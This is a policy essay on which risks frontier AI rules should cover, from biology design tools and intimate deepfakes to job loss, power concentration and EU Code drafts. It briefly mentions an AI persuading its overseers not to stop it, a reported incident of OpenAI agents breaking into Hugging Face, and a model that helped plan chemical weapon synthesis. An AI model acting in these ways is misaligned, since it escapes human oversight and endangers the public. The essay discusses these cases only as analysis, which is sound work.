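Specialised biological models pose the opposite problem, because the possible harm is clearly severe but the models are not general-purpose. Some predict the shape of proteins, and others propose new proteins or stretches of DNA. They can speed up drug development, but in principle they could also help an expert make a virus more dangerous.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models to existing law because someone who builds one to do harm intends or can foresee that harm, and so is much easier to hold liable. They made one exception, counting a foundation model as frontier AI if someone could adapt it to pose a severe risk in one narrow field.

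Their reason works well for a tool built to find poisons, but less well for one built for medicine. The developer of a protein design tool has no harmful intent, and can foresee misuse only in the general way that the developer of a chatbot can. One example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released in 2025. It was trained on DNA from a huge range of species and can write new sequences. Its developers foresaw the danger and left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. But they also published the weights, so others could try to train the missing ability back in.

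The boundary is also unclear for Evo 2. Its training data spans all of life, which could count as broad, and people can adapt it to many tasks in biology. It could therefore be called a foundation model, though few people would call it general-purpose.

Copying is a problem for specialised models too. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its protein model, in November 2020. Anderljung and colleagues recount that two years later another group had reproduced it and released a version that ran faster and needed much less training data. Refusals are also no easier to design for specialised models than for chatbots, because a program that receives only a DNA sequence has even less information about the user's purpose than a chatbot that receives a question in English.

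Two US administrations have tried other approaches. President Biden's 2023 order gave models trained mainly on biological sequences their own reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of the figure for general-purpose models. That threshold ended when the order was revoked. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 focused instead on physical materials, calling for institutions with federal research funding to use only DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. This requirement would apply regardless of which model, if any, produced the design. The newer frontier rules don't replace the threshold for biology models, since California's SB 53 covers foundation models designed for general use and the European Code covers only general-purpose models.

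The frontier rules do apply when a general-purpose model operates a specialised one. The Code lists access to other AI models among the possible sources of systemic risk. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described an experiment in which researchers connected a language model to the internet and an automated laboratory. In some cases the model did not refuse to plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons.

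Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 specialists can use a design tool well enough to make a dangerous virus, and that one person in 10,000 would want to. The expected number of dangerous users is 200 ÷ 10,000, or 0.02. If a frontier model can run the tool and explain each step to anyone with basic training, 20,000 people might be able to use it, and the expected number rises to 2. Almost all of that risk depends on the frontier model, even though the specialised tool does the designing.

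The criterion covers a novice who needs a frontier model to use a specialised biological tool, provided weaker models can't give the same help. It doesn't cover an expert who works directly with the tool, however many people could die, which is a reason to write a separate rule for biological tools.

### Sexual images and chatbots in a crisis

Making a convincing fake picture of a person doesn't require a frontier model. In February 2019, Nvidia released StyleGAN, a narrow model that generates realistic faces of people who don't exist, and later that year people discovered fake social media accounts using its pictures. Other fairly weak models have since made it easy to put a real person's face on a naked body. The harm to that person can be grave and lasting, but stricter tests for the next frontier model would leave the existing tools in use.

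A model can't determine whether the person in a picture agreed to an edit, but a law on publication can make liability depend on consent. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act applies regardless of which model made the image or how much computation was used to train that model.

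Chatbots that worsen a mental health crisis are a less obvious case, because the most popular chatbots often run on frontier models. A person who is thinking about suicide may confide in a chatbot for weeks, and its replies may affirm those thoughts instead of directing the person to help. But weaker chatbots can do this too, and a stronger model may be more likely to detect the danger.

The better model can still cause more harm in total if more people use it. Suppose a weak chatbot has 10,000 conversations a year with people in crisis and responds harmfully in 2% of them, or 200. A frontier chatbot responds harmfully in only 0.5%, but it has 100,000 such conversations, so 500 are harmful. A rule that applied only above a certain level of capability would miss the weak chatbot, which is four times as likely to respond harmfully to a person in crisis.

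California dealt with this in a separate law, SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, about two weeks after SB 53. It applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest taking a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The law sets no threshold for computation, so a small company with an old model has the same duties as OpenAI. The passage of both laws is some evidence that a narrow frontier law need not prevent legislators from acting on other harms.

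The European approach leaves more room for overlap. The Code's list of examples for companies to consider includes non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material and public mental health. The specificity requirement probably excludes them for now. But if users formed such strong emotional bonds with a new model that large numbers of them withdrew from other people, and no weaker chatbot had this effect, the risk would meet that requirement. It might then qualify in Europe as a large-scale harm to public health. It would probably still not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm unless thousands of people died or suffered grave injuries.

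For now, the first condition is enough to exclude both harms. The criterion is most useful in cases like this, because nobody has to decide whether the harms are less serious than a cyberattack. But a state with a frontier law and no equivalent of SB 243 leaves these people unprotected, even if it applied the criterion correctly.

### Job loss

The best case for treating job loss as a frontier risk is that the largest losses may depend on abilities that only the newest models have. A model that can do a month of an accountant's work might replace the accountant, whereas one that can do only a few minutes of it saves them some time. Job loss could also affect far more people than most cyberattacks do, and losing a career can damage a person's health and family as well as their income. Developers also know things that governments don't, such as which kinds of work their customers are handing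 over to AI. Requiring developers to publish that information would give governments more time to prepare.

Whether job losses could meet OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars depends on what people count as damage. If five million people lost jobs that paid $60,000 a year, they would lose $300 billion in annual wages. Their employers would save the same amount, and might pass some of it on to customers as lower prices. The damage would exceed OpenAI's threshold within a year if the workers' losses count, but there might be no damage if only total output counts. Measurement can't settle which of these to count. The question doesn't arise under SB 53, because lost wages are not property damage and layoffs are not on its list of incidents.

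The best argument against including economic power is that the harm comes from the same ability as the benefit. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens and still sell it to nearly everyone, but it can't make a model unable to replace accountants without making it less useful to customers who want their accounts done. A safety test would therefore have no safeguard to check. The regulator could only allow the model or hold it back, and holding it back would mean deciding how productive the economy may become, which is a decision for elected governments.

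A duty on the newest model may also come too late for many people who lose their jobs to AI. Companies often take years to reorganise their work around a new tool, so many of the job losses in a given year may be due to models that are no longer at the frontier.

The case against seems stronger for any rule that could delay a release. It doesn't apply to a duty to disclose how customers use a model, because disclosure doesn't restrict anything.

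### Concentration of power

Power could become concentrated in the hands of AI developers, their richest customers or a government. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways AI persuasion might cause this. Large companies, campaigns and states might get the best models first and use them to influence everyone else. Even if everyone had equal access, developers could still decide which positions their models will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could instead spread power by helping small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

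The best case for including this risk is that ordinary law may be too slow, and those enforcing it may overlook the relevant conduct. Competition authorities usually examine markets, prices and mergers, so they may not notice that a company is keeping its most capable model for its own use, or has given one politician special access to it. Frontier rules already require some developers to report on unreleased models, so officials could ask who can use them and for what. Irreversibility, which seemed a better guide to severity than suddenness, also favours inclusion, because a group with enough power can change the rules that would have allowed others to remove it.

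One argument against treating concentrated power as a frontier risk is that more capable AI is only one of its causes, alongside money, data and political connections. There is also no obvious way to test a model for this risk. Frontier rules could make the problem worse, because the largest companies can most easily meet expensive duties, and a government that controls access to the best models gains considerable power. Courts, elections, a free press and competition law exist to limit power from any source, and a safety regulator staffed by specialists in biology and computer security would be poorly suited to replace them.

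Separating the gradual version of the risk from a sudden one resolves much of this disagreement. Suppose a general wants to seize power but needs the obedience of thousands of soldiers and officials, many of whom would refuse. If frontier models could do enough of their work, including running weapons and surveillance, the general might no longer need them. A coup carried out this way would be a violent event that depended on frontier capabilities, and it would meet both conditions as clearly as a large cyberattack. Lawmakers would then need evidence that models could really replace the people whose refusal now protects everyone else. A company's slowly growing influence over politics involves no such event. Whether it threatens public safety depends on whether the term includes people's ability to govern themselves, and the criterion relies on an answer to that question without any argument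 for it.

The table below applies the two conditions to each case. It splits the first condition in two because a risk can fail it by coming either from a specialised model or from general-purpose models of any strength.

| Case | Comes from a general-purpose model? | Depends largely on frontier capabilities? | Severe threat to public safety? | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass political persuasion | Yes | Doubtful, since a small trained model matched GPT-4o | Only if damage to democracy counts | Values first, then evidence |
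| A model that persuades its overseers not to stop it | Yes | Probably | Yes, as part of loss of control | Evidence |
| An expert who uses a specialised biology model | No | No | Yes | The first condition |
| A novice who needs a frontier model to run the biology model | Yes | Yes, if weaker models can't help as much | Yes | Evidence |
| Sexual images made without consent | Not necessarily | No | Grave for each victim, but not mass harm from one event | The first condition |
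| A chatbot that worsens a mental health crisis | Usually | No, on present evidence | Grave for each victim, but usually spread over many separate cases | The first condition |
| Job loss | Mostly | Partly, and often after a delay | Only if lost livelihoods count | Values, and whether a safety rule could help |
| Gradual concentration of power | Partly | Partly | Only if self-government counts | Values |
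| Sudden seizure of power with frontier models | Yes | Yes, as described | Yes | Evidence |

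## How these risks differ from the concerns of AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study how AI systems, mostly ones already in use, affect fairness, privacy, working conditions and people's ability to challenge decisions. Most of the harms they study are general AI harms, which the scoping criterion leaves to other rules. Some of these researchers are among the criterion's strongest critics.

In one of the best-known cases in AI ethics, the Dutch tax authority used a scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff would check, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and demanded repayments that many could not afford. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one of the causes, and it was far simpler than the models behind today's chatbots.

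### A refused loan and a pathogen

The contrast with frontier risks is easier to see in lending, because banks record their decisions. Suppose a bank uses a formula to score 10,000 applicants from each of two ethnic groups that are equally likely to repay, and the formula approves 7,000 people from the first group and 5,500 from the second. At the first group's approval rate, another 1,500 people from the second group would have received loans. A statistician could find this gap in the bank's records without seeing the formula.

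| Question | Discrimination in lending | Help with a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm? | Particular applicants, often from groups that already face discrimination | Anyone the disease reaches |
| Has it already happened? | Yes, many times | No known outbreak has come from a frontier model's help |
| Does it depend on capability or use? | Mostly on how the lender uses the score | Largely on what the model can do |
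| Who can prevent it? | The lender, and regulators who can inspect its decisions | The developer before release, and suppliers of dangerous materials |
| What counts as evidence? | Records of decisions, complaints and court cases | Tests of models, laboratory trials and expert judgment |

The two fields distrust each other mainly because they have different standards of evidence. Someone used to working from court cases may conclude that the pathogen risk is speculation because it has no victims yet. A biosecurity specialist will answer that by the time there are victims, it is too late to keep the model from the attacker. Each standard suits the harms it was developed for. A laboratory test is fairly weak evidence about discrimination in lending, because a model that treats every group alike in the test may stop doing so once a bank gives it postcodes and spending records.

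Who suffers also affects political support for protection. Most voters may never be at risk from a particular scoring formula, so protection against it can't depend on their self-interest. Almost anyone, however, can imagine catching a new disease. An epidemic doesn't strike everyone equally, since poorer people often live in more crowded homes, but nobody can be sure of escaping it.

### Where the contrast fails

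Frontier models also discriminate, and greater capability doesn't reliably fix this. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research on African American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against it. A tester who looked only for openly racist answers might miss this prejudice.

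That finding means discrimination depends partly on capability. It refutes the simpler claim that bias is a defect of crude systems and will disappear as they improve, though it doesn't by itself satisfy the first condition of the criterion.

When many institutions use the same general-purpose model, the harm can also change. Suppose three banks each use their own formula, and each formula wrongly refuses 20% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse the same good applicant is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three banks switch to one model with the same error rate, and it judges each applicant the same way every time, the chance rises to 20%. Among 10,000 good applicants, the number who can't get a loan from any of the three rises from 80 to 2,000. This happens even though no bank has become less accurate, and the model doesn't need to be at the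 frontier.

Prevention is also less neatly divided than the table suggests. A bank can measure its own decisions and stop using a model, but it usually can't retrain the model or inspect the training data. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, point out that developers are often the only ones who can check and clean that data. Outside researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large dataset for training image models, only because the dataset was open. Developers are as well placed to prevent that kind of harm as they are to prevent harm from pathogens.

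The division between documented and speculative harm has also changed since 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave researchers a real incident to use in studying loss of control, though not one with mass casualties.

The two fields largely agree on methods. The Center for Democracy & Technology praised the draft European Code for requiring independent assessors and for making companies set a level of risk they would not accept, but objected that these duties did not extend to discrimination and privacy. Incident reporting under EU law already covers some concerns of both fields, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer may therefore have to report a kind of harm that is not among the risks the Code always requires it to assess.

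### Whether frontier risks distract from present harm

Just before the summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, which coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). According to UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions that signed the letter, the organisations complained that the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. They wanted attention paid to threats "in the here and now".

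Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* also objected to the guest list, saying that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited" and that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. This objection would stand even if the summit had chosen the right subjects, because a narrow agenda does not justify inviting a narrow range of people. Hospital staff and the public, for example, have an interest in how governments prepare for a pathogen.

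The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, signed a later letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), which describes how distraction might work in practice. The letter concerns the third draft of the European Code, which made assessing many rights risks optional. The signatories warned that independent assessors would examine only the risks a company had identified, and that the company could refuse to share information about risks it hadn't selected. On this account, discrimination could lose attention even if everyone still cared about it, because the assessor's contract wouldn't mention it.

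Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim as it applies to public opinion. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. The University of Zurich, where both work, quoted Gilardi as concluding that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

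This is good evidence that fear of catastrophe doesn't displace other fears, at least right after people read a few headlines. Years of coverage might have a different effect. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the study that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false, though it accepts that some people do use one worry to dismiss another. The study doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because it measured what people worry about, not what institutions do.

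Survey participants can take on a second worry without giving up the first, but a legislative committee that spends a month on frontier models can't spend the same month on welfare systems. Regulators also have to divide limited staff between risks. In the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter supported a proposal for 200 people to implement the EU AI Act, 100 of them in the AI safety unit. If the Commission paid for the safety posts but not the rest, fewer officials might work on bias even if public concern about it stayed at the level Hoes and Gilardi found.

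Public concern also doesn't become law unless somebody drafts a bill, finds votes for it and overcomes the companies that oppose it. To test the claim about legislatures, researchers would need to compare what similar parliaments did about general AI harms with and without a frontier bill on the agenda. Few parliaments have passed frontier laws, and they differ in many other ways, including how many AI companies are based in their jurisdictions. California has passed laws on both frontier models and companion chatbots, which shows that a legislature can do both, but these laws don't show how many other bills ran out of time.

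Some evidence suggests that present harms help draw attention to AI in general. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, while concern about AI rises when messages deal with nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks, and their paper is a preprint, so the finding needs independent confirmation. If it holds, people who want rules on frontier risks have a practical reason to stop treating AI ethics as a rival field.

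On the best evidence so far, the distraction objection is therefore wrong about public opinion, but it may still be right about institutions. It is strongest where a fixed list determines what someone has to examine.

### Whether the word "frontier" suits the companies

Gina Helfrich argued in *The harms of terminology* (2024) that people should reject the term "frontier AI". Critics say that the term is vague and that it serves the companies whose products it describes. These two charges need separate answers.

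The term "frontier AI" had little settled meaning when governments adopted it. Brigitte Nerlich wrote on the blog Making Science Public (2023) that she searched Scopus, a database of academic articles, shortly before the summit and found only nine results for the term. The earliest was a 2019 article about AI in medicine. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, explains that definitions matter because they can affect how well a law works and whether anyone can enforce it.

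*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* describes "frontier" as very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that governance should not focus only on those models. Lawmakers can also replace the word with a number, as California does with its threshold for training computation. The threshold may be a poor guide to danger, but developers can't easily dispute whether it covers their models.

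A numerical threshold for models doesn't remove the vagueness about risks, however. A company whose model exceeds the European threshold still has to judge whether a particular harm, such as discrimination in lending, is "specific to" the most advanced capabilities. It makes the initial judgment itself, and the answer affects how much work it has to do. The charge of vagueness is therefore more serious for the choice of risks than for the choice of models.

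Hugging Face made the second charge about the first draft of the European Code. In *EU AI Act*, a summary of its comments, the company wrote that the draft over-represented "remote and speculative risks" and followed definitions put forward by some large developers. It believed this would shut out smaller organisations and was unlikely to prevent harm effectively. Another post, *EU AI Act* (2025), made a similar complaint about the third draft and also objected to reduced transparency. Hugging Face has interests of its own, since its business depends on many developers being able to publish models cheaply. The July 2026 breach of its own systems has also made at least some frontier risks harder to call remote.

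Large developers have mixed interests in which risks count as frontier risks. Duties to test for pathogen and loss-of-control risks fall almost entirely on them, so they have a financial reason to oppose those duties, unless the cost keeps competitors out. They have a clearer interest in excluding discrimination, privacy violations and harm to users, because their products can already cause these problems. If companies have shaped the criterion in their favour, the evidence is most likely to be in these exclusions.

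The joint letter about the third draft contains some evidence of this. It quotes the drafters' explanation that they wanted "to make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by adopting a framework many companies already used. The signatories replied that, with one exception, none of the industry frameworks cited was meant to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in any meaningful way. If the law covers certain risks because companies already chose to track them, the companies have in effect chosen the scope of the law.

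That is a good reason to distrust the exclusions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since a company may support a sensible boundary for selfish reasons. For the risks the criterion includes, there is also evidence from outside the companies, such as the British government's tests of how far models can get in a simulated cyberattack. Nothing comparable supports the exclusions, which rest on the claim that other laws will deal with the harms.

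### What happened to rights in the EU Code

The charge that the limit treats rights as secondary is easiest to examine in the European Code, because its drafters published three earlier versions. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates these to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to 10 July 2025.

| Version | Discrimination | Privacy and intimate images |
|---|---|---|
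| First draft | A named systemic risk, if large-scale and illegal | Large-scale privacy infringements mentioned as a possible further risk, with an open question about sexual images |
| Second draft | A named systemic risk, if large-scale and illegal | Companies had to consider them |
| Third draft | Optional | Optional |
| Final text | Companies must consider it | Companies must consider them |

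The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave discrimination the same status as cyberattacks and weapons. Its examples included widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and many products inheriting bias from the same underlying model. The discrimination category covered bias in the model itself but not deliberate misuse. A developer would have had to assess the lending example even if it didn't think the risk was specific to the frontier.

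The third draft moved discrimination to the optional list. The drafters reasoned that a systemic risk must arise from high-impact capabilities, and that these other harms were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues added another possible motive. One participant at a workshop on the draft had described a need to reduce the demands on companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI innovation.

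Eight of the people who negotiated the Act protested to the European Commission. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025) wrote that voluntary treatment of these risks "was never the intention" of their agreement. They accused the code's drafters of confusing two steps. The Act first uses capability or reach to decide which models pose a systemic risk. The provider of such a model, they argued, must then assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy, whether or not the risk comes from advanced capabilities.

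The wording of the Act partly supports each side. Its definition of systemic risk begins with the requirement of specificity, which supports the drafters. The letter quotes only the later part, which lists fundamental rights. But the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of possible systemic risks, which is hard to explain if only risks specific to the frontier count.

The drafters' reading looks odd when the Commission designates a model for its reach, because the rules then don't cover most of the harms that reach makes worse. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that fell below the computation threshold, according to its makers. The Commission could still have designated it, partly because of how many people and businesses used it. But R1's popularity would mainly have spread ordinary harms such as bias and privacy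 violations, which the third draft would not have obliged DeepSeek to assess.

Critics also appealed to an international consensus. The joint letter cited the 2025 edition of the international safety report, but the next edition dropped bias and privacy. Another of their precedents, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI, is stronger. It mentions harmful bias and privacy among the risks that companies should address, and according to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the Act's preamble took its explanation of systemic risk almost entirely from that code.

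The final text restored part of what the third draft had removed. Discrimination, privacy and sexual images are now among the examples that every signatory must consider, but each still has to pass the test of specificity. Only if a risk passes must the company develop scenarios for it, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The four named risks always receive this full assessment without having to pass the test.

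The third draft required levels of acceptable risk only for the named risks, whereas the final text generally requires them for every systemic risk a company identifies. It also lists "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that can cause systemic risk. But a bank's biased scoring will usually fail the specificity test, so the result in practice may be close to the third draft's. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a response by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, welcomed some progress but concluded that business interests had come before requests for stronger protection of rights.

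Whether this makes rights secondary depends partly on which rights people mean. The right to life is also a fundamental right, and a rule that prevents an epidemic protects it. The Code always requires an assessment of risks to some rights, but requires one for other rights only when a test is met, which will seldom happen. The drafters justify this difference on the grounds that other laws protect the second group, so their justification depends on how well those laws work.

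### Whether the other rules arrived

In March 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology went through the laws that the drafters were relying on and found gaps in each. The following points assume that a bank buys a credit-scoring system built on a frontier model:

- **The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.** The supplier of the scoring system must manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the supplier may be unable to remove it.
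- **The General Data Protection Regulation.** This law limits how companies use personal data. Whether it applies to a trained model depends on a separate assessment of each model, and regulators have left companies to choose many of the remedies.
- **The Digital Services Act.** Its duty to assess risks to rights covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A bank's scoring system is neither.
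- **The Digital Markets Act.** It covers only the companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

The organisation had a stake in the argument because it wanted rights included in the Code. There are also protections that the drafters didn't name. For example, EU law has prohibited racial discrimination in access to services since the early 2000s, whatever software a bank uses. An applicant can rely on that law after being refused, if they can find out that discrimination was the reason. The rules for high-risk systems matter because they require someone to look for bias before an applicant is refused.

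The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI. The duties for uses such as credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits were due to begin on 2 August 2026 and will now begin on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers will begin on 2 August 2028. The Commission still gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. For the 16 months after that date, it can fine the developer of a frontier model for failing to assess the risk of cyberattacks, while the supplier of a biased scoring system has no duty under the Act to test it for bias.

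The delay shows that the promise of complementary rules has so far failed for lending and welfare in Europe, judged by the timetable the drafters could see when they made it. An applicant turned away in 2027, before the delayed law applies, will not have its help. This doesn't show that the frontier rules caused the delay. The Commission gave as its reason for proposing it that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and the delay might have happened even if nobody had written a Code.

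American states have moved faster on some general AI harms, though unevenly. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. Illinois passed its frontier law later that year. Texas dropped its broad bill on impact assessments and passed a narrower law, which also took effect in January 2026. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then postponed it.

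The difference between the Illinois and Texas laws matters for the kind of scoring formula described above. The Texas law prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate, and unequal results alone don't prove intent. The Illinois law covers discriminatory effects, so it could apply to a formula that merely copies past decisions, but only in employment.

For lending, Americans rely mainly on older federal law, which has prohibited credit discrimination since the 1970s. That law remains in force, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent. Such cases are the best legal fit for a formula that is biased unintentionally. Applicants may still be able to sue, but they have to notice the pattern themselves, whereas a regulator could have found it in the bank's records.
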